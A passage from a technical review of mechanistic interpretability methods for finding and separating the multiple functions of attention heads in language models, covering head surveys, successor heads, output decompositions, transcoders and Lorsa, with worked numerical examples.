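Here $g_i$ and $h_i$ measure how active the two halves of pair $i$ are. Softmax turns the sum into an attention pattern, and training rewards matching the original head closely and keeping few features active. The name refers to a table with a row for every query feature and a column for every key feature, in which only the diagonal entries contribute to the sum. If this worked, each diagonal entry would be a separate match that researchers could inspect.

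The method fitted poorly in its simplest form, where each half of a pair is a single number. The researchers wanted a normalised squared error of at most about 0.25 with far fewer active features than the head has dimensions, and they struggled to achieve both. The limit on active features matters because singular value decomposition already reproduces the score exactly with one term per dimension, so a learned list that needs as many terms is no simpler.

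About a thousand induction features produced nearly all of the net effect, however many features the researchers allowed. The other features were usually inactive when the researchers studied one head at a time. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together, these features were active, but their positive and negative effects tended to cancel. Some of the induction features were specific, such as one for surnames and another for syllables in words that start with C or K.

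The method fits poorly and may have missed some of these heads' reasons for attending, so its results don't show that they have only one. The features shouldn't be counted as a thousand separate reasons either, because they seem to be parts of one general rule. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that pairs of single numbers are too simple to describe how heads attend. They have moved on to pairs of vectors, so that one entry could cover a whole rule such as induction.

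### Different reasons on prompts of the same task

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduce a method called ACC++ that explains one attention weight on one prompt. It differs from QK attribution mainly in taking competition between sources into account. It works as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions where it attends.
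2. Split the residual stream into what each earlier part of the model wrote.
3. Split each of these contributions along the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$. Each combination of an earlier component and a singular vector is a possible signal.
4. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight after softmax.
5. Remove the signals one by one, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a chosen threshold.

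The removed signals are the method's explanation of why the head attended. The method runs the procedure separately for the destination and the source, and it adjusts the input vectors to account for rotations and bias terms. It does not need a sparse autoencoder.

The stopping rule affects which reasons appear in the explanation, so a short list may omit other reasons that contributed. Suppose the rule were applied to the two matches in the "Aunt Mary Sue" table with a threshold of 0.2. If each match added 4, removing either one would be enough, so the explanation would list only one of the two joint reasons. If each added 8, it would have to list both.

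The main experiment uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researchers wrote 3,000 of these prompts in fifteen wordings, with the correct name first in half of them, as in this example, and second in the other half. They traced the signals on every prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the prompts by how many signals they shared. The prompts separated cleanly by name order for GPT-2 small, while the wording mattered more in Pythia-160M.

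Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the correct name in both groups, but it receives different signals in each. The researchers compared one typical prompt from each group. The combined signals for the two prompts had a negative cosine similarity at the destination and a similarity close to zero at the source. On the prompt where the correct name, "Kelly", came second, four heads had marked it as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 wrote a matching feature at the destination, which led head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name came first, head 9.9 could not use this match and relied on more general signs of parallel structure. A match between features for proper nouns contributed on both prompts.

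The same head can therefore find the right name in more than one way. These matches all serve the same purpose on this task, so they are related reasons and not evidence of QK polysemanticity.

The "second item" signal is also strong outside names. Its strongest examples in other text include the "y" that follows "x" in computer code and the "2" in "IRS-1 and IRS-2", which are two proteins. If head 9.9 also attends in those places, a rule about finding names would not cover everything it does. The examples don't show whether it does, because they show where one signal is strong, and the head's attention depends on all its signals together.

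The descriptions of the signals also call for caution, because a language model wrote them. In a larger automated test on GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions fitted a signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text. Franco and colleagues call such descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. The method also assumes that singular vectors correspond to features. An earlier study, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, gives some support for this. In its toy model, a few singular vectors were enough to explain the head's attention only when a feature pair that the head had learned was present. But weaker pairs can share a direction in a crowded head, and ACC++ could count two such reasons as one.

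A test in several languages gave a similar result. The researchers translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced the signals in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used mostly the same heads in every language, but many of the signals differed, and more closely related languages tended to share more of them. So a head can respond to signals specific to French on one prompt and signals specific to English on another while doing the same job on both.

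## How to detect several kinds of output

To determine how many kinds of information a head writes, researchers have to examine its OV circuit, because knowing what makes the head attend to a token is not enough. The OV matrix is the same for every text, so they can start by analyzing it without running the model.

### From one token to another

Elhage and colleagues work out how a head would change the next-token scores if it gave all its attention to a single token. They multiply the OV matrix on both sides:

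$$M=W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E$$

Here $W_E$ turns a token into its starting vector, and $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score for every next token. The column of $M$ for "Paris" lists how much the head would raise or lower each token's score after attending to "Paris". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has around 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look for the largest ones or summarise the matrix in a single number.

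Copying is the easiest pattern to summarise. If a head copies, most entries on the diagonal of $M$, where a token affects its own score, are positive. A common summary, the copying score, uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $M$:

$$\text{copying score}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}$$

Positive eigenvalues suggest copying, as in the tests for induction heads. Here, they belong to groups of tokens that tend to raise one another's scores. The copying score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix, whose positive and negative eigenvalues balance. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, the eigenvalues suggested that ten of the twelve heads copied to a significant degree, and the researchers reached the same conclusion by inspecting the matrices directly.

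A head can have a perfect copying score and still do something else. Suppose that a head reads only the tokens "1", "2" and "3". It raises the score of the token it attends to by 1 and the score of the next number by 5:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\5&1&0\\0&5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

All three eigenvalues are 1, so the copying score is 1, although the head counts upwards far more strongly than it copies. The score's numerator is the sum of the eigenvalues, which always equals the sum of the diagonal, so it does not depend on how a token affects other tokens.

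The copying score can be undefined for a head that does not copy. The toy OV circuit for dates and brackets writes features at right angles to the ones it reads, so all the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ are zero and the fraction becomes 0/0. Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These also measure copying and do not count a head's other outputs.

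Researchers who already know which output they are looking for can check a single entry of $M$. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does this for chosen pairs of source and target tokens. It assigns roles to heads separately, using attention measured on the prompts under study, because a head's role can depend on the kind of text.

### Testing for many relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use the same matrix to test for twenty relations, such as country to capital, adjective to comparative and English to French. For each relation $R$, they collect a set $D_R$ of word pairs $(s,t)$. They then calculate how often the target $t$ is among the $k$ tokens that the head raises most when it attends to $s$:

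$$\phi_R=\frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf{1}\left[\,t\in\text{top}_k(M_s)\,\right]$$

where $M_s$ is the column of $M$ for $s$. For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 in Llama 3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as implementing a relation if it succeeds on at least 15% of the pairs. With forty countries, six correct capitals would be enough. The researchers chose this threshold partly by comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones.

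The scores predict much of what heads do on real input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the country-to-capital score correlated at 0.85 with the heads' actual outputs on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". In another test, removing the heads with the highest scores for this relation cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

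For some relations, the weights predict what heads do less accurately. The correlation for mapping a word to its last letter was 0.67 when heads could attend only to the word itself, but 0.36 when they could also attend to the rest of the prompt. Elhelo and Geva take this as a sign that some heads perform different operations depending on the context.

In counts of the relations each head implements, one head often implemented several, and smaller models tended to put more relations on a single head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* claims the opposite, that polysemanticity increases with scale because larger models pack more functions into each head. The counts are evidence against this, but they cover only twenty relations, and a larger model may do many things not on the list.

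Counting relations can also overstate how many unrelated outputs a head has. A head that maps countries to their capitals and languages implements two relations on the list, but the single description "write facts about the country" covers both. A head that maps countries to their capitals and verbs to their past tense would be a much better candidate for OV polysemanticity.

To find relations that are not on the list, Elhelo and Geva look for the tokens whose vectors $W_{OV}$ lengthens by the largest factor. They then give GPT-4o the head's strongest outputs for those tokens and ask it to describe the pattern. This produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The other 38% are not necessarily mixed, because a head may respond to features that earlier layers add to a token's starting vector.

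A head may also write information for later heads rather than for the prediction, and $M$ does not show this. Kissane and colleagues followed one such output in GPT-2 small, on prompts that mention two names and then repeat one of them. Head 8.6 helps head 9.9 find the name that was not repeated. To see how, the researchers combined the OV circuit of head 8.6 with the QK circuit of head 9.9:

$$\left(W_{OV}^{8.6}f_i\right)^{\top}W_{QK}^{9.9}\,g_j$$

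This gives the effect of a feature $f_i$, read by head 8.6, on how strongly head 9.9 attends to a name with feature $g_j$. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in these effects over 100 prompts. The pairs raised attention to the name after "and" when the repeated name had first appeared before "and", and lowered it when the repeated name had first appeared after "and". These opposite effects of head 8.6 both steer head 9.9 towards the right name, so they are not evidence of polysemanticity.

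### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

The best-known estimate of how many heads are polysemantic comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane et al., 2024), which surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by the features in their outputs. For each layer, Kissane and colleagues joined the 64 numbers that each of the 12 heads produces before its output matrix into one vector of 768 numbers. They trained one SAE per layer on these vectors, rather than one per head, so that it could also find features spread across several heads.

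Each feature direction $d_i$ then consists of twelve slices, one for each head. The researchers used the length of a slice to estimate how strongly that head writes the feature. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

Suppose a feature has a slice of length 3 for one head and slices of length 0.25 for each of the other eleven. The main head's share is $3/(3+2.75)=0.52$, so a share of about half can still mean that one head dominates.

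For every head, they selected the ten features with the largest shares. One annotator then examined the texts in which each feature was active, the tokens it promoted and the source positions it came from. To trace the sources, the researchers held the attention pattern fixed. A feature's activation, before biases and the step that sets negative values to zero, is then a sum over heads and sources:

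$$\sum_h\sum_s A^h_s\,\left(w_{i,h}\cdot W_V^h\,x_s\right)$$

where $w_{i,h}$ is the part of the encoder that reads head $h$. Each term measures how much one head contributed to the feature by reading one source.

The annotator sorted the heads as follows:

| Top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
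| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

Only the 14 heads in the top row counted as possibly monosemantic, so Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks.

The method recovered several heads that earlier research had identified. For instance, all ten features of head 6.9 involved induction, and all ten features of head 4.11 were consistent with a previous-token head. The annotator mostly did not know in advance which heads others had studied.

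The researchers also checked one polysemantic head without using SAEs. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes "pic.twitter.com/" web addresses with random-looking characters. They wrote prompts for both tasks and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 increased the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, more than removing any other head in the layer.

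This confirms that head 10.2 matters for two tasks that look unrelated. It does not show whether the QK circuit, the OV circuit or both are mixed, because the ablation removed the whole head. A single OV rule might serve both tasks. Elhage and colleagues found that copying heads raise the probability of the token they attend to and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. If head 10.2 works this way, attending to a digit would promote that digit, and attending to one fragment of a web address would promote other fragments that look like it. In that case, only the QK circuit might be mixed.

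### What the 90% figure measures

A head's top ten features are a small sample of what it writes. The features of a second role may rank lower, so some of the 14 candidates may be polysemantic too. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence that a head has one role. They treat unrelated features as much stronger evidence that it has more than one, although a head with one role can fail the test for several reasons.

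Requiring all ten features to fit may overstate polysemanticity. Eight heads counted as polysemantic because of only one or two exceptions, and a single odd feature may be an SAE error. If we count these heads as monosemantic, the estimate of polysemantic heads falls to 122 of 144, or 85%.

Many SAE features are also hard to interpret. In samples of 30 features per layer, the researchers could interpret 80% on average, and only 60% in layer 8. If the top ten features of a head were like a random sample, the chance that all ten would be interpretable is

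$$0.8^{10}\approx0.11$$

So even if every head had a single purpose, only about 15 of the 144 would have ten interpretable features. This is close to the 14 that passed, but it does not show that the other heads each have a single purpose. Features with a large share in one head may be easier to interpret than average, and many heads had features that were interpretable but plainly unrelated. The calculation does show that a strict test on ten features can fail most heads for reasons unrelated to polysemanticity.

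The result also depends on how the annotator grouped the features. Head 8.1 passed because its top ten features all involve copying prepositions. For example, one promotes "with" after the head attends to an earlier "with", and another does the same for "from". These features promote different tokens, but they all follow the same rule. The rule was easy to recognise because prepositions are a familiar class. If a head copied any word it found, its top ten features might promote "Paris", "seven" and "blue", and an annotator who grouped features by topic would call it polysemantic. To see the rule, the annotator would have to compare each output with its source. The broad and narrow labels for head 5.10 raise the same difficulty.

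The survey also can't separate the QK and OV circuits, because it uses only outputs. A head's output depends on where it attended, so a difference between output features can come from the QK circuit. Kissane and colleagues say they leave the QK circuits largely unexplained.

Two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, illustrate this. Both have features for the same output, such as "a hyphen comes next", but head 5.1's features were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text. On random tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy rose from less than 0.3 to more than 0.7 as the matching stretch grew longer. Head 5.5 already gave that token about 0.7 when only one token matched. The researchers then took longer matches from ordinary text and changed a token so that only one token still matched. Average attention fell from 0.55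 to 0.05 in head 5.1, but was still 0.43 in head 5.5.

An annotator might count two roles for a head with both sorts of feature, although the head would be copying the next token in each case. The 90% figure is therefore an estimate of how many heads have output features that look unrelated, not how many have a mixed OV circuit. It also covers only one small model from 2019. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer estimate of how common polysemantic heads are in GPT-2 small or a larger model.

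### The successor head

Detailed study of a single head can give stronger evidence than a survey. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that promote the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They used a version of the token-to-token matrix in which the token first passes through $\text{MLP}_0$, the neurons of the model's first layer:

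$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The researchers tested each head on eight kinds of series, including numbers, months, days and letters. A head succeeded on a token if it raised the token's successor more than any other item in the series. Heads that succeeded on more than half of the tokens counted as successor heads. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head, 12.0 (L12H0 in the researchers' notation), succeeded on eight times as many tokens as the next best.

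A head that promotes "Tuesday", "February" and "8" may be producing one kind of output rather than three. Gould and colleagues found features that record a token's place in its series modulo 10, so "2", "32", "February" and "second" share a feature. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head promoted "eighth". This suggests that one rule, "write the next item", covers several series. However, the same features did not work for days and letters, so the head may handle those differently.

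To see what the head does on ordinary text, the researchers sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the prediction with its average and measured how much the loss rose. They sorted the cases in which the head had helped by the tokens it attended to and the correct next token. The last column of the table shows each category's share of the total benefit in a repeat of the experiment that used outputs from randomly chosen text instead of the average:

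| Category | Condition | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next token is the successor of one of the five most attended tokens | 33% |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter begins the most attended token | 11% |
| Copying | The next token is one of the five most attended tokens | 11% |
| Greater-than | The next token comes later in a series than one of the five most attended tokens, but is not a successor | 10% |

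In the original version of the experiment, succession accounted for 38.2% of the benefit, and 28.7% fit none of the categories. In one example of the acronym category, the head attends most to "Defense" and the next token is "OSD".

Not all four categories are separate kinds of output. The head's weights favour later items in a series over earlier ones, so attending to "first" promotes "third" as well as "second". Greater-than cases may therefore be a side effect of an imprecise succession rule. The evidence for copying is weaker, because to count as copying, the next token only had to be among the five tokens the head attended to most. Copying was also almost absent from the cases where this head helped the correct token more than any other head did.

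Succession and acronyms are much harder to cover with one description. Gould and colleagues considered this pair the cleanest example of polysemanticity found in a language model at the time. They also collected 64 prompts with numbered lists, and on every one, head 12.0 contributed more to the correct number than any other head did.

The shares depend on which effects the researchers count. When they measured only the head's influence through later layers, succession accounted for 6.5% of the benefit and greater-than for 12%.

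The sorting also combines the two circuits, because each category specifies both what the head attended to and what token followed. The head seems to attend to items in a series in some texts and to the words of a name in others, which suggests a mixed QK circuit. To examine the OV circuit separately, researchers could feed it the same token in both roles. If "Monday" raised the logits of both "Tuesday" and acronyms ending in M, the head would be writing two kinds of information from one source, and the context would determine which was useful.

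### Separating changed values from changed attention

A more informative approach than ablating a whole head is to change the text and split the resulting change in the head's output into two parts. Let $A_s$ and $x_s$ be the attention to source $s$ and its vector in the original text, and let $A'_s$ and $x'_s$ be the same quantities in the changed text. Then

$$\Delta\text{output}=\underbrace{\sum_s A'_s\,W_{OV}\,(x'_s-x_s)}_{\text{changed values}}+\underbrace{\sum_s (A'_s-A_s)\,W_{OV}\,x_s}_{\text{changed attention}}$$

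The split is exact because multiplying out both sums leaves only the new output minus the old one. It requires two texts whose positions line up.

The toy head with the year rule and the mixed OV circuit shows how this works. If we put the "1" of "1776" inside a bracket instead of after a month, the head still gives it 0.997 of its attention, but the head's output now indicates a bracket instead of a date. The whole change is in the values part. If we instead replace "776" with an ordinary word, attention to the "1" falls from 0.997 to 0.1. No source vector changes, because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones, so the whole change is in the attention part.

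Separating the attention and values parts for head 10.2 could show how each of its two tasks depends on them. A large values part would not prove that the OV circuit produces several kinds of output, because a head that only copies words also has a large values part whenever the copied word changes. Researchers would still have to check whether one description covers the head's outputs.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use this split to study how models detect changes to their own activations. They added a vector for a concept to the residual stream at one of ten marked positions and asked the model which position had changed. In each of three models, they selected 32 heads that influence whether the model reports a change. They then removed one part of the change from these heads' outputs at a time. For concepts that the models detected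 relatively well, the share of correct answers was:

| Model | Nothing removed | Attention part removed | Values part removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 38.8% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7% | 74.1% | 13.9% | 2.6% |

The values part mattered more in all three models. This is not very surprising, because the change was at a source position, where it directly affects the vector the head reads.

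The comparison also depends on a choice in the formula. Suppose that a head's attention to one source rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the value it reads there rises from 1 to 3. The output rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. We can divide this change in two ways:

| Method | Values part | Attention part |
|---|---|---|
| New attention with the change in value | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Old attention with the change in value | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |

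Both divisions are exact, but a different part is larger in each. They differ by the interaction, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which exists only because attention and value changed together. Zou and colleagues include it in the values part, as in the top row, so their results may overstate how much the values matter alone. Reporting the interaction separately would avoid this problem.

They split changes in attention scores in a similar way. With $q$ and $k$ for the original query and key, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$,

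$$\Delta\text{score}=q'\cdot(k'-k)+(q'-q)\cdot k$$

In Qwen3-4B, removing the part due to changed keys reduced correct answers from 48.3% to 32.1%, while removing the part due to changed queries reduced them only to 43.6%. If a head stops attending after an edit to the text, separating the two parts can help show whether the cause is at the source or the destination.

Once researchers know that a task depends on the values, they can look for the OV directions the task uses. *Beyond Components* does this by giving each singular direction of a head a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the numbers to keep the model's predictions nearly the same while using as few directions as possible. The lower an OV direction's number, the more the method replaces that direction's contribution with activations from an altered prompt.

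Running this method on digit copying and on web addresses would directly test the OV circuit of head 10.2. If the two tasks relied on directions that barely overlap, the head would probably be writing two kinds of information. If they relied on the same directions, that would suggest a single kind of output.

Researchers can also measure such overlap between heads. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the OV circuits of heads in their small language model, giving more weight to directions that matter on real text. The heads seemed to read from distinct sets of directions and write to slightly less distinct ones, which would let heads with similar attention patterns carry different information. The researchers describe these effects as very weak.

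## Methods that split attention into single-purpose units

An attention head that does several things uses one set of weights for all of them, so identifying its functions does not separate them. Several groups have therefore tried to replace a layer's heads with a larger set of units, each of which attends for one reason and has one effect. Luger and colleagues expect such a unit to look roughly like an attention head, perhaps of a different size. They suspect that a good replacement would split their head with the year and newline rules into three units and keep the answer selection head whole.

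For layers of neurons, researchers already have a tool of this kind. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the activations it reads. It replaces neurons that respond to several things with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Attention is harder, because each unit also needs a rule for where to attend. The main methods handle the two circuits as follows:

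| Method | QK side | OV side |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement layer | Learns a new QK circuit for each unit | Learns a new OV circuit for each unit |
| Multi-token transcoder | Mixes the original heads' attention patterns | One direction per unit |
| Lorsa | Learns new QK circuits, each shared by a group of units | One direction per unit |
| Singular-vector masks | Keeps or deletes singular directions of each head | Keeps singular directions or feeds them an altered prompt |
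| Parameter decomposition | Splits query and key weights into simple components | Splits value and output weights in the same way |

### A wider attention layer

Jermyn and colleagues first tried the most direct approach, training a layer of many simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. They used their penalty on the product of the QK and OV nuclear norms to keep unrelated behaviours in separate heads without splitting induction between heads. In some versions they also encouraged sparse attention patterns.

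Computing nuclear norms directly is expensive, but there is a cheap substitute. For a given $W_{QK}$, the query and key weights with the smallest total of squared entries satisfy

$$\min_{W_Q^{\top}W_K=W_{QK}}\left(\lVert W_Q\rVert^2+\lVert W_K\rVert^2\right)=2\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_{*}$$

For example, a circuit with one direction of strength 4 could come from query and key weights of sizes 1 and 4, or from weights that are both of size 2. The squares add up to 17 in the first case and 8 in the second, so penalising the squares favours the second, where the sum is exactly twice the strength.

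Some heads in the trained layer implemented particular skip-trigrams and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers' best guess is that they had not optimised the training well. Scaling to large numbers of heads was difficult, and they had many settings to choose from but no clear measure for comparing them. They still think the approach could probably work, though not easily, so its failure is not good evidence against dividing attention into heads of this kind. They turned to simpler experiments that each addressed part of the problem.

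### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder does not have to learn where to attend, because it reuses the attention patterns of the original layer. For each feature $i$, it works as follows:

1. An encoder computes the feature's activation $a_i$ at every source position, much as in a sparse autoencoder.
2. A learned list of weights $\ell_i^h$, one for each head, mixes the heads' attention patterns into one pattern for this feature. The transcoder uses that pattern to move the activations to their destinations.
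3. A decoder writes the result along a single direction $d_i$.

Leaving out constant terms, the output is

$$\text{output}(\text{dest})=\sum_i d_i\sum_{\text{src}}\left(\sum_h \ell_i^h A^h_{\text{dest},\text{src}}\right)a_i(\text{src})$$

The list of weights also includes an artificial head that always attends to the current position, so a feature can act like a neuron without moving information between positions.

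The weights can be negative, so a feature can cancel unneeded attention. Suppose one head attends to "1" from both "776" and the closing bracket in "1)", while a second head attends to "1" only from the bracket. A feature that gives these heads weights of 1 and −1 attends to "1" only from "776", which neither head does alone.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many of the features had clean attention patterns. One attended to whatever was surprising, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code broke its pattern. Others attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it, and the researchers could not identify why.

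They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. A transcoder that can mix heads has more freedom and should do at least as well in any case, so the evidence is the size of the gap. The single-head features also looked worse, attending much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. A feature tied to the first head in the example above would do this when it also read the "1" from the bracket.

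The researchers took this as moderate evidence that behaviours are spread across heads. Heads that attend for several reasons could produce the same result, because the attention attributed to a feature tied to such a head would include attention unrelated to that feature. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses a transcoder that deliberately ties each feature to a single head. Every head has its own encoder, so no feature can combine the outputs of two heads. This identifies the head each feature came from, but it may require more active features if the language-model result carries over to CLIP. The method splits only the heads' outputs, not their QK circuits.

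Multi-token transcoders also leave the QK circuits unexplained. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the interesting step is choosing which answer to attend to, and the transcoder copies that choice from the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues developed QK diagonalization to explain these circuits.

The same researchers also trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together and compared it with separate autoencoders for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same error. This suggests that some information belongs to units spanning both layers, which analyzing one layer at a time may miss. They chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there, so other pairs of layers may share less.

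### Lorsa

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns where to attend as well as what to write. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained it to predict the output of each attention layer in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Every unit reads one direction $w_v$ at the source and writes one direction $w_o$ at the destination. Its activation is

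$$z(\text{dest})=\sum_{\text{src}}A_{\text{dest},\text{src}}\,(w_v\cdot x_{\text{src}})$$

and only the units with the largest activations write anything. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 of them are active at each position.

Ideally, each unit would also have a QK circuit with a single dimension. But performance fell sharply when the researchers made the QK dimension smaller than in the original heads. Giving each of the thousands of units its own full-sized QK circuit would take too many weights, so each group of 64 units shares one. A layer of Pythia-160M then has 96 QK circuits instead of 12, and the replacement has eight times as many weights as the original.

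He and colleagues acknowledge that a group of units sharing a QK circuit is almost the same as an ordinary head, except that only some of its outputs are active at a time. Lorsa therefore separates outputs much more than it separates reasons for attending. The units in some groups have no clear connection in meaning. Their shared QK circuit might combine several reasons for attending, or it might follow one broad rule, such as attending to the previous token, that serves many unrelated outputs.

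A unit can appear to follow a single rule even if its QK circuit contains several. Suppose a shared QK circuit contains both the year rule and the newline rule. A unit that reads only the feature for "1" would be active for years and inactive for newlines, so its examples would show only the year rule. The researchers interpret units by the product of attention and value at each source, which cannot show what else the QK circuit does.

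The units are often easy to describe. One performs induction only for the word "you", for example after "thank". Two induction heads of the original model, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, some units carry numbers to the end of a sum. For "36+62=", three units together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in the same way. Each unit has a simple description, but it takes several of them to move one number.

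To check such descriptions more widely, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe units from some examples and predict their behavior on others. Lorsa scored higher than a sparse autoencoder in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15.

Lorsa reconstructs the layer's output slightly better when it learns its own QK circuits, but the original attention patterns are enough for most of the reconstruction. With the original query and key weights held fixed, it left 12.4% of the variation in the output unexplained, compared with 11.3% when it learned new ones from scratch.

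To see how units relate to the original heads, the researchers counted how many heads it took to account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. The researchers report in the main text that about 25% of units are spread across several heads, which fits the share that needs at least three. In the appendix, they also count the units that need two.

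Most Lorsa units were inactive, and early attempts failed to find units that work together across layers, as a previous-token head and an induction head do. The team has since combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLP layers. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users of that interpretability platform can now use both kinds of unit to trace how Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, processes a prompt.

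### Singular-vector masks

*Beyond Components* assigns a number to each singular direction of a head rather than training new units. Training lowers the numbers for directions that are unnecessary for a task.

When the method lowers the number assigned to an OV direction, it fills the gap with activations from an altered prompt, so that later layers still receive realistic input. For a QK direction, it removes that part of the attention score without replacing it.

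Replacement could mislead on the QK side. Suppose a direction adds 6 to the score of any name, and the altered prompt has different names in the same places. Replacing the direction's contribution changes nothing, because it is 6 in both prompts. Training would then push the direction's number to 0, although the head may depend on it to find names. Deleting the contribution exposes that dependence by lowering the score from 6 to 0. The researchers also argue that replacement would put two incompatible sets of scores through the same softmax.

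A low number for an OV direction therefore suggests that the task does not depend on how that direction's content differs between the two prompts, while a low number for a QK direction suggests that the model can do without that part of the score. The method learns the QK and OV numbers separately, and for one task at a time, so it does not by itself link a reason for attending to a result or give a complete list of a head's units.

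On a task about gendered pronouns, *Beyond Components* reports that some of the directions consistently shift the model's prediction towards "he" or "she". The researchers could control the model's answer by scaling these directions.

Whether singular directions are the right units depends on whether they line up with features. Franco and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, they do for the QK matrix. The simplest case is a head that should attend when feature $f_1$ is at the destination and $f_2$ is at the source, in a space where all the features together are spread evenly in every direction. To give this pair a high score and other pairs low scores, training turns $W_{QK}f_2$ towards $f_1$, and $W_{QK}^{\top}f_1$ towards $f_2$. Applying one step after the other brings us back to where we started, up to a scale factor:

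$$W_{QK}^{\top}W_{QK}\,f_2\approx\alpha f_2$$

This equation defines a singular vector. Another theorem shows that the match still holds approximately when the features are spread less evenly, as long as they do not overlap too much.

If a head has several pairs, its singular vectors can match the features only if the features are at right angles to each other, as singular vectors always are. The researchers proved that when overlap is penalized, as in their toy model, the best arrangement puts the features a head uses at right angles. This agrees with the toy run in which each of 20 pairs got its own singular vectors.

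In that run, the researchers set a different target score for each pair, from 26 down to 7. Equal scores would have left the decomposition ambiguous, as in the toy OV circuit for dates and brackets. The theorems also apply only to QK matrices, so they do not justify treating the singular directions of an OV circuit as separate kinds of output.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues look for units in the weights, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. They take the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix and split it into a sum of simple components,

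$$W_Q\approx\sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

and do the same for the keys, values and outputs. A query component reads one direction $v_c$ in the residual stream and can add a different vector to the query of every head, so the method does not assume that units stay within heads.

Many sums of components would reproduce the same matrix. To choose between them, a small network estimates how necessary each component is at each position, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each component by a factor between $g$ and 1 and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. It can therefore remove some or all of a component with $g=0$, but it leaves a component with $g=1$ unchanged. It chooses some factors at random and searches for others that disrupt the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties discourage using many components at one position or using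 any component often.

Searching for removals that damage the output reveals components that only seem unnecessary. If two components cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. A test that always removed all the seemingly unneeded components together could miss this.

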